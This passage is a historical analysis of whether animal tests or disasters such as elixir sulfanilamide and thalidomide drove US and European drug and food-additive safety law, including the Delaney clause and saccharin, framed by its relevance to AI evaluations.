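# Did laboratory evidence or disasters drive safety regulation? Drugs, chemicals, pesticides, biotechnology and the lessons for AI evaluations

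## How to tell what caused a safety rule

A familiar account, widely accepted among scholars of regulation, holds that legislators regulate drugs, pesticides, food additives and industrial chemicals only after people have died. Carpenter and Sin (2007), in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, call it "commonplace" to say that new regulatory statutes follow crises, tragedies or scandals. For instance, the US drug law of 1938 came after an untested medicine, elixir sulfanilamide, had killed 105 patients (Akst 2013, *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*).

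Regulators have made some safety rules without any known victims, acting on the results after scientists fed a substance to rats or worked out a reaction in the atmosphere. How often that happens, and why, matters for AI evaluations, which are structured tests that developers and government institutes run to learn what an AI model can do, or tends to do, outside ordinary use. If legislators act only after disasters, an evaluation that finds a dangerous ability can do little more than help prepare a law that comes after the harm. If test results have sometimes been enough, it is useful to know under what conditions.

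It is hard to tell whether test results or disasters caused a safety rule, because both often precede it and people who already wanted the rule cite whichever is more persuasive. The word "tragedy" is also used broadly. Carpenter and Sin's list of critical events includes the gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal and the birth defects from the sedative thalidomide, but also Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* and Ralph Nader's report on car safety. If a gas leak and a book count as the same kind of cause, the theory is nearly impossible to refute, since almost any law follows some accident, book or report.

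### Evidence, disasters and rules

*Laboratory evidence* means findings from controlled tests (on animals, cells, bacteria, chemical reactions or AI models) that scientists run before, or independently of, harm in ordinary use. If a chemist identifies the poison in a medicine after patients have died, that finding counts as evidence from the disaster, because nobody would have looked for the poison without the deaths.

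A *field disaster* is visible harm to people or the environment from a product or activity in actual use. The word "visible" excludes some serious harms. Cancers may take as long as 30 years from first exposure to appear (Melnick, Thayer and Bucher, 2007, *Conflicting Views on Chemical Carcinogenesis Arising from the Design and Evaluation*), so a chemical that slightly raises the rate of a common cancer could kill more people than an explosion does without anyone being able to identify the victims. A *near miss* is an accident or exposure that could have caused serious harm but did not.

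Rules also come in two kinds. A *statute* is a law passed by a legislature that creates or changes an agency's powers. A *decision under a statute* is a ban, limit or suspension that an agency issues under its existing powers. A statute takes much more political effort. In the US, it needs time on a crowded agenda, majorities in both houses of Congress and usually the president's signature. A decision needs officials to judge that the evidence meets a standard already in the law, and courts to let that judgement stand. In 1977, for example, the US Food and Drug Administration proposed to ban the sweetener saccharin because it caused cancer in laboratory animals. The Office of Technology Assessment, then Congress's advisory body on science, explained that the food law left the agency no choice. In *Assessment of Technologies for Determining Cancer Risks From the Environment* (1981), the same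 office counted some two dozen US laws that aimed to reduce exposure to cancer-causing substances. Any of them might let a test result lead to a restriction without a new vote in Congress.

A disaster may lead to a statute, and laboratory evidence may then drive decisions under it for decades. Someone who asks what "caused regulation" of a chemical can get opposite answers depending on whether they mean the statute or a decision made under it.

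### Three tests of causation

The order of events is the easiest thing to check. If an agency banned a product before anyone could see harm from it, that harm did not cause the ban. But a rule that follows a disaster may not be based on anything the disaster revealed. For example, the political scientist Thomas Birkland notes in *Can Investigations of Disasters Go beyond Rhetoric to Yield Meaningful Lessons?* (2013) that the US government launched the Department of Homeland Security two days before it set up the commission to investigate the attacks of September 11, 2001. Laboratory evidence can influence officials only once they learn of it, which may be years after a company finishes the experiment.

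The next evidence to consider is the reasons officials gave, whether in the preamble to a ban, a committee's report or speeches in the chamber. These reasons deserve more trust for agency decisions than for statutes. A court can strike down a ban if the agency's recorded evidence does not support it, so the agency has reason to record what it actually relied on. Legislators don't face that pressure, and a speech about a named victim is more persuasive than one about tumour counts. Birkland also warns that interested parties use disasters to argue for goals they already had, and cites the push to invade Iraq after September 11, although Iraq had nothing to do with the attacks.

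The remaining question is whether the rule would have come without the disaster. We can't know for certain, but we can often tell from the record whether the measure was already pending, and whether legislators or officials had refused it when its supporters had only laboratory evidence. If a bill sat in committee for years while the test results were public, then passed within weeks of a mass poisoning, the poisoning prompted action that the test results alone had not. If the bill was already advancing, the poisoning may only have made it pass sooner. If an agency acted when there had been no victims, laboratory evidence is the likely explanation, though a disaster with another product or in another country may have made officials more willing to act on it.

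A rule's timing and content can also have separate causes. A disaster may explain why a legislature acted when it did, while years of laboratory work may explain what the law required.

### Focusing events

Political scientists call the sudden events in the familiar account "focusing events". In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), John Kingdon drew on interviews with people who worked on US health and transport policy to explain why some issues get attention and others wait. He described three largely independent "streams", which Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) summarises as recognition that something is a problem for policymakers, the development of workable proposals, and the political climate of elections, lobbying and public mood. A policy becomes possible when the three meet, which Kingdon called a window of opportunity. A window can open because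 an indicator changes, such as a crime rate or a health statistic, or because a focusing event pushes an issue onto the political agenda.

Kingdon also counted powerful symbols and the personal experiences of policymakers as focusing events. Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, argues for dropping those and keeping only events with a time and a place. Birkland defines a potential focusing event as one that is rare and harmful, affects a specific community, and becomes known to elites and the public at the same time. A rat study fits this definition poorly, because it has harmed no person, the people at risk may not know that they are at risk, and specialists read the result long before anyone else. It is not an indicator in Kingdon's sense either, because it predicts harm rather than counting harm that has already happened.

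Disasters have those advantages and still often fail to change policy. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, studied natural disasters and industrial accidents and found that most focusing events change which issues dominate a field's agenda. Interest groups then try to widen the issue or contain it. Birkland concludes that an event can break a deadlock or speed up an existing trend, but that there is no guarantee it will change policy. Birkland's *Lessons of Disaster* (2006) examines what else has to be present: media coverage, an issue that matters to much of the public, organised groups that care about it, and policy ideas that have already been worked out.

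US policy on floods and earthquakes shows that a disaster can do little to change prevention policy. After the Midwest floods of 1993, Congress raised the sum available for preventive work from 10 to 15 per cent of federal relief spending per disaster. Experts had lobbied for a programme that would fund prevention before disasters, but Birkland reports that the money was still paid out only after one had struck. From 1988 to mid-1996, spending under the main prevention programme came to less than 2 per cent of spending on general disaster relief, because quick relief brought larger political rewards.

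In *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*, Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021) compared 85 countries over eight years and found that neither the number nor the severity of natural disasters was generally associated with better policies for reducing disaster risk. The result applies only loosely to drugs and chemicals, since a natural disaster has no manufacturer that a government can order to stop. But it does show a flaw in starting from a list of famous safety laws and looking backwards for their causes. That method will usually find a disaster behind each law, but it overlooks the disasters that led to no law.

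### How an animal cancer test works

In most twentieth-century disputes over chemicals, the laboratory evidence was an animal cancer test, which compares tumours in dosed and undosed rats or mice, usually over about two years. *Guidelines for Carcinogen Bioassay in Small Rodents* (Sontag, Page and Saffiotti, 1976) sets out the US National Cancer Institute's procedure.

To find the right dose, technicians give small groups of animals five different amounts of the chemical in a 90-day trial. They look for the *maximum tolerated dose*, which is roughly the highest dose that leaves the animals no more than 10 per cent below their normal weight and does not shorten their lives except through tumours. The National Toxicology Program, a US government testing programme, began its study of acrylamide, a chemical that forms in fried starchy food, with an even shorter trial. For 14 days, groups of four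 male and four female rats drank water with one of six concentrations of acrylamide, or with none. At the highest concentration, one male died and the males and females weighed 56 and 64 per cent as much as the controls, so that dose was plainly too high for a two-year study.

For the main experiment, staff randomly assign young animals to groups of 50, each of a single sex. Sontag and colleagues recommend testing at least two dose levels, the maximum tolerated dose and a fraction of it, in both sexes of two species. The OECD's *Test No 451 Carcinogenicity Studies*, an international guideline, requires at least three dose levels. A control group lives in the same conditions and eats the same food without the chemical, so the chemical is the only likely explanation for a difference in tumours. Dosing normally lasts 24 months, most of a rodent's life.

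Staff then dissect every animal, including those that died early, and pathologists examine the tissues under a microscope. This step involves judgement. Melnick and colleagues describe a benzophenone study in which the increase in kidney tumours among male rats became significant only after pathologists examined additional slices of kidney. Finally, statisticians compare the groups, adjusting for animals that died of something else before a tumour had time to form.

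Some animals develop tumours without being dosed, which complicates the comparison. In one experiment that Melnick and colleagues discuss, 64 per cent of undosed male rats had testicular tumours, against 94 per cent of those that breathed the most methyl-*t*-butyl ether. The experimenters and an international review panel dismissed the increase, partly because the tumour is so common in that strain. But evaluators attributed two bladder tumours among 49 female rats to anthraquinone, because the historical rate was 0.1 per cent and the bladder lining also showed early changes.

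### Why testers use high doses

Critics have long objected that testers give animals far more of a chemical than any person would meet. The reason is arithmetic. Suppose that a dose gives 1 animal in 100 a tumour, and that undosed animals never get that tumour. Each animal then has a 0.99 chance of staying free of it, and the chance that a whole group of 50 stays free is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605.

About 60 per cent of the time, the experiment would show no tumours. A 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one requires 0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, where *n* is the number of animals. That gives *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1, so the experiment would need 299 animals.

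Even then, a single tumour would convince few people. If none of the 50 controls has a tumour, the difference is statistically significant (Fisher's exact test, one-sided, at the 5 per cent level) only if at least five of the 50 dosed animals have one. A dose that gives tumours to 1 animal in 10 on average would produce that result only about 57 per cent of the time. At 1 in 5, the figure is 98 per cent.

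Yet a risk of 1 in 100 would mean 10,000 cancers among a million people. To detect it, testers can use more animals or raise the dose. A study in rats and mice with three dose levels and a control already takes 800 animals, and with 299 in each group it would take almost 4,800. So testers raise the dose, assuming that a chemical that causes tumours in many animals at a high dose will cause them in a few at a low one.

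A weak test can therefore make a dangerous chemical look safe. Early animal studies of benzene found no cancer, although benzene was already known to cause leukaemia in people. Melnick and colleagues attribute those results to too few animals, missing controls, short studies and low exposures. Better experiments later found tumours at several sites in rats and mice. Under the Environmental Protection Agency's test rules, a negative result is valid only if at least half the animals in every group survive to the end of the study.

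High doses bring the opposite risk, that a chemical may cause tumours only by poisoning the animal in a way that ordinary exposure would not. Every result also needs *extrapolation*, which means using effects on test subjects, often at high doses, to infer effects on people at ordinary doses. Toxicologists scale the dose by body weight, or model how each species absorbs and breaks down the chemical. A committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, judged the high-dose rodent test useful for identifying hazards but not enough by itself to estimate human risk accurately. How well animal tests predict human cancer remains in dispute.

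### The Ames test and the burden of proof

Since the 1970s laboratories have had a faster first check than a two-year study. The *Ames test*, which the biochemist Bruce Ames developed at Berkeley, shows within a few days whether a chemical causes mutations in bacteria. It uses strains of *Salmonella* with a defect that stops them from making histidine, an amino acid they need to grow. A technician mixes the bacteria with the chemical, usually adds liver extract to imitate how an animal's body would change the chemical, and spreads the mixture on a plate with almost no histidine. Only bacteria in which a new mutation has undone the defect can form colonies. Many more colonies than on an untreated plate mean that the chemical damages DNA, which is a sign that it may cause cancer. The test can miss carcinogens that work without causing mutations, and it can flag mutagens that do not cause tumours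 in animals.

How a regulator can use either test depends on the *burden of proof*, the rule on who must produce the evidence. Under *premarket approval*, a company may not sell a product until a regulator has reviewed evidence about it, so an unexplained tumour in a rat keeps the product off the market until the company resolves it. For a product already on sale, the regulator often has to show danger, and each doubt about doses, strains or pathology becomes a reason to leave it on sale. Melnick and colleagues, who worked at the US institute for environmental health research, describe the underlying disagreement. One side would take precautions while the size of the human risk is still uncertain, and the other thinks the cost is unjustified until someone has clearly demonstrated harm in people.

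## Drugs: two mass poisonings that made safety testing compulsory

Until 1938, US law left the burden of proof for most medicines with the government. The Food and Drugs Act of 1906 let officials seize a drug that carried a false label or fell below its declared strength. Cavers, who helped draft the act's replacement, explains in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938* that a lethal medicine could stay on sale under the 1906 act as long as it met its own standard and its label was accurate. Only vaccines, antitoxins and similar products needed approval before sale. Congress had imposed that rule in 1902, a year after contaminated batches killed several children, according to *History of Federal Regulation*.

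### The elixir

In June 1937 a salesman for the S.E. Massengill Company of Bristol, Tennessee, reported that customers in the southern states wanted a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a new drug against streptococcal infections. Patients had taken it safely as tablets and powder. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) describes how the company's chief chemist, Harold Watkins, found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a chemical used as antifreeze. Akst reports that the product was 72 per cent diethylene glycol, 16 per cent water and 10 per cent sulfanilamide, with raspberry extract, saccharin and caramel for taste. Massengill's laboratory checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance. Nobody tested it on animals before it was sold, and no law required such tests.

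Before the first bottle of the elixir left the factory, medical journals had published studies linking its solvent, diethylene glycol, to kidney damage. Ballentine writes that a few simple animal tests would have shown that the elixir was deadly. The published evidence made no difference, because neither the company nor the government had a duty to look for it.

Massengill sent out 633 shipments, beginning in early September. On October 11, doctors in Tulsa, Oklahoma, told the American Medical Association (AMA) about several deaths, and the AMA's laboratory identified the solvent as the poison. The victims, many of them children with sore throats, were ill for one to three weeks and showed signs of kidney failure. The usual count is 105 deaths, of 71 adults and 34 children. Cavers, writing soon after the law passed, put the number at 73 at least and perhaps more than 90.

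The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) put nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists on the search. One doctor in South Carolina said that none of his five patients had died, but four had. An inspector who asked around town heard about a dead lumber-mill worker and found the bottle on his grave, where the family had placed it by custom with his other sickroom things. Of the 240 gallons Massengill had made, the searchers recovered 234 gallons and a pint, so less than six gallons had killed all the victims.

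The FDA had no power to seize the product for being poisonous, so it relied on the false label. "Elixir" implied a solution in alcohol, and the product contained none. If Massengill had called it a "solution", Ballentine notes, the agency would have had no authority to recover it.

### What the deaths added to the bill

Congress had been considering a stronger law since June 1933. Officials and outside lawyers had written the bill for Rexford Tugwell, the assistant secretary of agriculture, and Senator Royal Copeland of New York introduced it. It covered cosmetics and advertising as well as food and drugs. It would have required drug labels to list ingredients and give full directions for use. It would also have allowed the government, for the first time, to seize a medicine because it was dangerous when taken as the label directed.

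All of these powers applied after a drug went on sale. Cavers thought a licensing system would have protected consumers much better, but that Congress would never have accepted one. He also doubted that anyone could yet solve its scientific and administrative problems. He conceded that the poisonings might well have happened even if Congress had passed any of the earlier bills, which would only have given the FDA a better reason to seize the bottles.

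Within weeks of the deaths, Copeland introduced a separate bill on new drugs. It barred companies from shipping a drug that experts did not generally recognise as safe unless the secretary of agriculture had found it "not unsafe for use". Representative Virgil Chapman of Kentucky introduced a fuller version, which a House committee added to the main bill. President Roosevelt signed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act on June 25, 1938.

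Under the new-drug section, a company had to send the government its safety studies, the drug's composition, a description of its manufacture, samples and the proposed label. The secretary could refuse the application if the tests were inadequate, if they showed the drug to be unsafe or did not show it to be safe, if the manufacturing was unreliable, or if there was too little information to decide. This moved the burden of proof to the seller. But the company could start selling the drug if the secretary did not act within 60 days, a period he could extend to 180.

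### How much the deaths explain

*Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* examines the 1938 Act as a case of the familiar account in which tragedy leads to regulation. Daniel Carpenter, who co-wrote it, returned to the case in *Reputation and Power*, a history of the FDA. According to *Reputation (FDA's Version)*, a review in Asterisk by a former FDA employee, Carpenter argues that the FDA and its allies in Congress, who shaped how people understood the deaths, were the main force behind the law.

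In this account, newspapers at first gave the poisonings limited attention because they saw the victims as mostly black, a description Asterisk repeats as fact. Keith Whittington, a political scientist who reviewed the same book in Reason Foundation's *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, calls that description inaccurate, because Massengill had sold the elixir nationally and many of the buyers were parents of sick children. Both reviews say the story changed when the secretary of agriculture, Henry Wallace, publicised the death of a six-year-old white girl. His official report included her photograph and her mother's letter. According to MDDUS's *Drugs that will take little lives*, the report presented the deaths as avoidable and became the basis for redrafting the bill.

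Cavers partly supports the doubts about a public outcry. The *New York Times* put the bill on its front page only once in five years, to report a disturbance in the Senate galleries. Five months after the Act passed, consumer groups were still writing to the FDA to ask what had happened to the bill.

Some law was probably coming anyway. Cavers recalled that there was seldom reason to doubt it, and the votes support him. The Senate passed versions in 1935 and in March 1937, seven months before the first deaths. The House passed one in 1936, but the bill died that June because the two chambers could not agree on whether the FDA or the Federal Trade Commission should police advertising. Congress removed that obstacle in March 1938 by giving the job to the commission in a different law, a plan that House members had started on before anyone took the elixir. FDA's *Part II*, a page of the agency's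 official history, credits the public outcry with propelling the bill through Congress, while Aronson, in *When I use a word . . . Medicines regulation*, writes that it hastened a law already in preparation. Aronson's version fits the votes better. Even after the deaths, apple growers who feared limits on pesticide residues persuaded a House committee to add a court-review clause so damaging that Wallace said he would rather keep the 1906 law. Negotiators from the two chambers later softened the clause.

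There is a much stronger case that the deaths led to the new-drug section. No earlier bill contained it, and the drafters had thought licensing politically impossible. In May 1938 the Senate passed Copeland's version of the section without debate.

Other drugs had harmed people without having that effect. Walter Campbell, who ran the FDA, pointed out at the time that dinitrophenol had killed and blinded people for years and that cinchophen, a painkiller, had caused fatal liver damage. The FDA had also exhibited dangerous products, including a radium tonic and an eyelash dye that had blinded a woman, in what a reporter called the "American Chamber of Horrors". The elixir, by contrast, was a single product that had killed its victims within weeks, and nobody disputed the cause. The remedy was also obvious, because a cheap animal test would have caught the danger. Carpenter's evidence shows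 that officials had to turn the deaths into an argument for licensing, but it does not show that they could have won licensing without the deaths. That seems unlikely, since four years of bills had not even included it.

### Thalidomide and the missing tests

In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company of Cincinnati applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative that the West German firm Chemie Grünenthal had introduced in 1957. Patients in dozens of countries, including pregnant women with morning sickness, were already taking it. The application went to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had joined the FDA a month earlier. As a graduate student in Chicago in 1937, she had worked on the animal experiments that followed the elixir deaths.

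Thalidomide's animal results looked excellent. Rats and mice survived such large doses that Grünenthal could not find a lethal one, and this became a selling point against barbiturates, on which people could fatally overdose. Kelsey and her colleagues, a chemist and a pharmacologist, were less impressed because the drug did not put the animals to sleep as it did people, which suggested that the animals might not be absorbing it the same way. They also found the long-term toxicity studies too thin, and thought many of the clinical reports read more like testimonials than experiments. Merrell could start selling the drug after 60 days if the FDA did not respond, so Kelsey repeatedly declared the application incomplete, which restarted the clock each time.

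In February 1961 Kelsey read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from a doctor whose patients had developed numbness and tingling after months on thalidomide. She asked Merrell to explain the nerve damage. During the war she had studied how drugs affect rabbit fetuses. In May she asked for evidence that thalidomide was safe in pregnancy, which Merrell did not have.

Kelsey had no evidence of birth defects before the public did. The first warnings came in late 1961 from Widukind Lenz, a paediatrician in Hamburg, and William McBride, an obstetrician in Sydney, who had both noticed that mothers of babies with missing or shortened limbs had taken thalidomide. Grünenthal withdrew the drug that November. By then it had harmed around 10,000 children, many of whom died soon after birth. *Two Thalidomide Disasters* (Hooper and Henderson, 2024) argues that myths about the FDA's part in the affair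 have led the agency to obstruct useful drugs for decades. Kelsey did not foresee the disaster, but gaps in the evidence were enough for her to delay the drug, because the 1938 Act let the FDA refuse any drug that the company had not shown to be safe.

The New York Review of Books is a little too generous in describing the US as having uniquely protected itself from thalidomide. Before Merrell withdrew its application in March 1962, it had given more than a thousand American doctors about 2.5 million tablets, supposedly for research. The FDA had no power to approve such trials in advance, and many of the doctors kept no proper records. Investigators later identified 17 affected children in the US.

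### Why rats misled and rabbits did not

Neither Grünenthal nor Distillers, which sold thalidomide in Britain, tested the drug on pregnant animals before putting it on sale. Such tests were not standard, though some companies already ran them.

When scientists did test thalidomide on pregnant animals, the results depended on the species. Rats given the drug lost some embryos and had smaller litters, but the surviving pups mostly looked normal. In April 1962 George Somers, a pharmacologist at Distillers, reported that rabbits given the drug had borne young with deformed limbs much like those of the children it had harmed.

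Biologists took about half a century to work out why thalidomide damages the limbs of human and rabbit embryos but not those of rats and mice. In 2010 a Japanese team found that the drug attaches to cereblon, a protein that helps determine which proteins a cell destroys. In 2018 two groups showed that in human cells the drug makes cereblon mark SALL4, a protein that embryos need to form limbs, for destruction. The rabbit versions of these proteins behave like the human ones, but small differences in the rat and mouse versions protect SALL4.

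If Grünenthal had tested pregnant rats in 1957, it might well have concluded that thalidomide was safe in pregnancy, unless someone had taken the smaller litters seriously. The rat results would have been a poor guide to humans because of a biochemical difference that nobody could have known about then. Regulators then asked for tests for birth defects in two species, usually a rodent and a rabbit. The disaster therefore changed both what counted as adequate laboratory evidence and who had to provide it.

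### A bill about prices becomes a law about efficacy

Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee had begun hearings on the drug industry in 1959 because he thought companies were charging too much. His bill would have made them license their patents to competitors after three years. It would also have required them to prove that a drug worked, since he believed patients were paying high prices for useless products. By the early summer of 1962 a Senate committee had removed much of the bill.

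On July 15 Morton Mintz of the *Washington Post* published a front-page story presenting Kelsey as the heroine who had kept thalidomide out of the country. Kefauver's staff had given Mintz the story, in what Carpenter, quoted in Asterisk, calls "a carefully timed leak designed to influence the passage of impending legislation". President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal in August, and in October he signed the Kefauver-Harris amendments.

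The amendments required companies to show in well-controlled studies that a drug was effective. They also ended automatic permission after 60 days, so companies now needed the FDA's explicit approval. The FDA could require animal tests before people received an experimental drug, and doctors generally had to get consent from patients in trials. The amendments left out Kefauver's patent proposals.

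Thalidomide explains some parts of the 1962 amendments better than others. It explains the controls on experimental drugs, since Merrell had handed out millions of tablets under the old rules. It had little to do with the efficacy requirement, because thalidomide was an effective sedative and the 1938 Act already covered safety. Whittington notes that FDA reviewers had already begun to weigh a drug's benefits against its risks, while opponents argued that the agency had no authority to judge efficacy. The amendments settled that argument in the FDA's favour. Thalidomide rescued a failing bill whose main health provision Kefauver had proposed for other reasons, whereas the deaths that led to the 1938 Act had added a new idea to a bill that was likely to pass in some form.

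### Britain and West Germany

The number of victims did not determine how fast governments acted. West Germany had several thousand affected children, more than any other country, but it was not the first to act. Its first general drug law, which took effect in 1961, required companies to register medicines but not to prove that they were safe or effective. Parliament tightened the rules in 1964, but did not pass a full approval system until 1976, which took effect in 1978.

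Britain had no general check on new medicines before thalidomide, although more than a hundred people had died under chloroform by 1864 and doctors had called for an inquiry. In 1963 the government set up the Committee on Safety of Drugs, which began reviewing new products in 1964. It had no legal powers and relied on companies' promise not to sell a drug without its consent. Parliament replaced this with compulsory licensing in the Medicines Act of 1968. The European Economic Community, which Britain had not yet joined, had told its members in 1965 to require authorisation before sale.

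Thalidomide was a near miss for most Americans, and the US had far fewer victims than either country, yet it passed its law less than three months after Mintz's article. Congress had a bill ready after more than two years of hearings. The US also had an agency that already reviewed new drugs and a sympathetic official whom the public could admire. West Germany had a much larger disaster, but its legislators had no comparable system to extend.

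### Stopping drugs before anyone is hurt

Since 1962, dangerous drugs in the US have usually been stopped by test results before anyone took them. A company tests a compound on cells and animals, then sends the results to the FDA before the first human trial. The agency has 30 days to stop the trial if the evidence suggests an unreasonable risk. Companies abandon many compounds before that point because they see liver damage in dogs or deformities in rabbits. Nobody is poisoned in these cases and they rarely make the news, so a history of drug regulation based on famous disasters will miss most of them.

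Carpenter (2007), in *Reputation and Power*, calls the difference between power over a drug before it is sold and power afterwards "crucial", because being able to keep drugs off the market lets a fairly small agency influence what kinds of experiments a worldwide industry runs.

Aronson points out that diethylene glycol has kept turning up in medicines around the world, sometimes through adulteration. Testing a drug before approval cannot show whether a supplier will later adulterate its ingredients. Approval also depends on how the drug will be used. In 1998 the FDA approved thalidomide for a painful complication of leprosy, with strict controls to keep it away from pregnant women.

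The FDA is now trying to rely less on the animal tests that the two disasters helped to make routine. In December 2022 Congress amended the drug law to make clear that companies could support an application for human trials with other methods, such as tests on human cells, miniature organs grown on chips, and computer models. In April 2025 the agency published a plan to phase out many animal studies, starting with those for monoclonal antibodies, drugs made from laboratory-produced immune proteins. These often bind so specifically to human targets that animals are a poor guide to their effects. The agency aimed to make animal studies the exception within three to five years. In December 2025 it issued draft guidance that would let developers of some antibodies skip the usual six-month toxicity studies in monkeys.

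The thalidomide case supports both sides of this debate. Tests in rats missed the danger, and a test of human cells that looked for the loss of the protein SALL4 would detect it today. But scientists know to look for SALL4 only because thalidomide had already harmed thousands of children. A test in a pregnant rabbit revealed the deformities in 1962, before anyone knew the protein existed.

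## Food chemicals: a law that made an animal result decisive

Twenty years after the drug law of 1938, Congress gave food additives a similar system of premarket approval. Until then the FDA had to show that an ingredient was unsafe. The Food Additives Amendment of 1958 instead required the manufacturer to show with "reasonable certainty" that no harm would result, according to EXTOXNET's *Food Additive Safety Laws*.

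The amendment set a stricter rule for cancer. Under its *Delaney clause*, named after Representative James Delaney of New York, the FDA may not approve an additive if the agency finds that eating it causes cancer in people or animals, or that it causes cancer in other appropriate tests. Congress added similar clauses to the laws on colour additives in 1960 and animal drugs in 1968.

### What the clause left to the agency

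Richard Merrill (1988), the FDA's chief counsel from 1975 to 1977, points out in *FDA's Implementation of the Delaney Clause* that officials still have to use judgement at the start. They decide whether a substance is legally a "food additive", whether a test was sound, and whether it showed cancer. They may also have to decide whether benign tumours count, or whether tumours in one sex of one species are enough.

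Once officials have found that an additive causes cancer, the clause gives them no further discretion. For other harms, such as liver damage, they can look for a dose that has no effect on animals and set a limit well below it. The clause forbids this for cancer, however weak the carcinogen is and however little of it people eat. Arthur Flemming, whose department included the FDA, told a House committee in 1960 that after such a finding "the limits of judgment have been reached". He said that nobody knew how to work out a safe dose of a carcinogen, so the FDA had no use for the power to set one.

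Critics often complain that the clause prevents the FDA from considering an additive's benefits. Merrill replies that the FDA has never thought the general safety standard let it consider benefits either.

The clause has large gaps. It does not cover pesticides on raw crops, ingredients that experts generally recognise as safe, or uses the government approved before 1958.

### Why Congress passed it without victims

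Delaney had chaired a select committee on chemicals in food. Open Casebook, a collection of legal teaching materials, traces the food laws of 1954, 1958 and 1960 to the committee's hearings. When he argued for his clause in 1957, his main example was the FDA's decision two years earlier to allow residues of Aramite, a pesticide that caused cancer in animals, at up to one part per million. Delaney told the House hearings that this decision had opened a door to carcinogens in food, and that the door "should be slammed shut and locked".

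The scientists who testified disagreed about whether every carcinogen has a safe dose. Francis Ray of the University of Florida admitted that some might, but because others did not, Ray recommended assuming, at least for the time being, that none did. Maurice Seevers of the University of Michigan said that every substance has a harmless dose and that Congress should not restrict the people who judge the tests.

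Flemming's predecessor opposed the clause. The department said its own bill would already keep carcinogens out of food, and that Delaney's wording could ban ordinary ingredients, since scientists could give animals cancer by injecting them with sugar or olive oil. The House committee left the clause out of the bill it approved in July 1958. Before the full House voted in August, the committee accepted a version that the department had reworded to exclude irrelevant tests. Merrill is sure that Congress would not have included the clause in 1958 without Delaney's insistence. The bill's sponsors may not have thought they were conceding anything, because officials had told them the bill meant the same with or without the clause.

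The clause also seemed likely to affect few substances. In 1957 Wilhelm Hueper of the National Cancer Institute, who wanted a ban, could name only four direct food additives, eight food colours and three classes of contaminants as possible targets. Opposing the clause was politically awkward, since people feared cancer more than almost any other disease. In 1960 Oren Harris, who chaired the House committee, wanted to give the FDA more flexibility, but warned that dropping the clause "would create so much fear in the mind of the American people".

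In 1950 children fell ill after eating Halloween sweets coloured with a dye called Orange No. 1, and the FDA began retesting food colours. This helps explain why Congress passed a new law on colours in 1960, but it does not explain the cancer clause, because the children's illness was poisoning from a high dose, not cancer.

### Cranberries, cyclamate and PVC bottles

On November 9, 1959, seventeen days before Thanksgiving, Flemming announced that inspectors had found the weedkiller aminotriazole in cranberries from Washington and Oregon. The chemical had caused thyroid tumours in rats. He advised shoppers not to buy cranberries unless they could tell the berries were clean, and sales collapsed. No one had reported an illness. The contamination was at most a near miss, and the rat tests were the only reason to consider it one.

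The Delaney clause did not cover pesticides on raw crops, so the cranberry scare was not its first use, although people often describe it that way. The berries were illegal under the 1954 pesticide law because the FDA had not approved any residue of aminotriazole on them. The scare may still have strengthened support for the clause. Flemming's department had resisted the clause in 1958 but asked for it in the colour law of 1960, and Merrill suggests that the scare had hardened Flemming's view.

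Cyclamate, an artificial sweetener, was a much more popular product. In 1969 scientists working for its manufacturer, Abbott Laboratories, found bladder tumours in eight of 80 rats that had eaten a high dose of cyclamate mixed with saccharin. Officials announced a ban within days of learning the result and cited the clause. The experiment could not show which sweetener was responsible, and some of the rats had also received a third chemical. In 1984 the FDA's own cancer committee concluded that cyclamate did not cause cancer, but the agency has never allowed it back into food. Companies could switch to saccharin, so few people had a strong reason to fight the ban.

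The clause could also apply to packaging. PVC plastic contains traces of vinyl chloride, the gas used to make it, which can pass into food and drink. The FDA cited the clause in May 1973 when it suspended approval of PVC bottles for alcoholic drinks, according to *Vinyl chloride*, by Soffritti, Sass and colleagues. The public did not yet know that the gas had killed factory workers.

By Merrill's count, the FDA had relied on the clause to keep a substance out of food only four times by 1988. That count doesn't include products that the clause may have discouraged companies from trying to sell. Merrill found that the FDA rarely received applications for additives that had caused cancer in animals, possibly because companies knew it would reject them.

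### Saccharin

People had used saccharin since the early 1900s. In March 1977 the FDA announced that it planned to ban it from food, after a series of rat experiments that ended with a study by the Canadian government. The Canadian scientists gave rats a diet that was 5 per cent saccharin, bred them, and kept their offspring on the same diet for life. The second generation was therefore exposed from the womb onwards. The main results were in males:

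| Male rats with bladder tumours | No saccharin | 5% saccharin |
|---|---|---|
| First generation | 1 of 36 | 7 of 38 |
| Second generation | 0 of 42 | 12 of 45 |

If saccharin had no effect, a gap at least as large as the one in the second generation would occur by chance in fewer than 2 of 10,000 experiments (one-sided Fisher's exact test).

Newspapers and comedians made fun of the saccharin dose given to rats. *Saccharin Risks*, a chapter of the Office of Technology Assessment's *Cancer Testing Technology and Saccharin* (1977), equated it to about 800 diet drinks a day and defended it as normal practice. Rats developed tumours in all three experiments that had followed two generations. But saccharin was among the weakest carcinogens detected in rats. Aflatoxin, a mould poison found in peanuts, was more than a million times as potent.

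The office also commissioned twelve quick laboratory tests. Of the ten finished in time, three were weakly positive and seven, including the Ames test, were negative. This made it hard to say how saccharin caused the tumours.

A weak carcinogen can cause many cancers if millions of people consume it. Estimates of saccharin's effect ranged up to several thousand new cancers a year in the US, and *Saccharin Risks* warned that they might be wrong by a factor of ten or even a hundred. Studies of people had found no clear link with bladder cancer, but most were too small or too short to rule one out.

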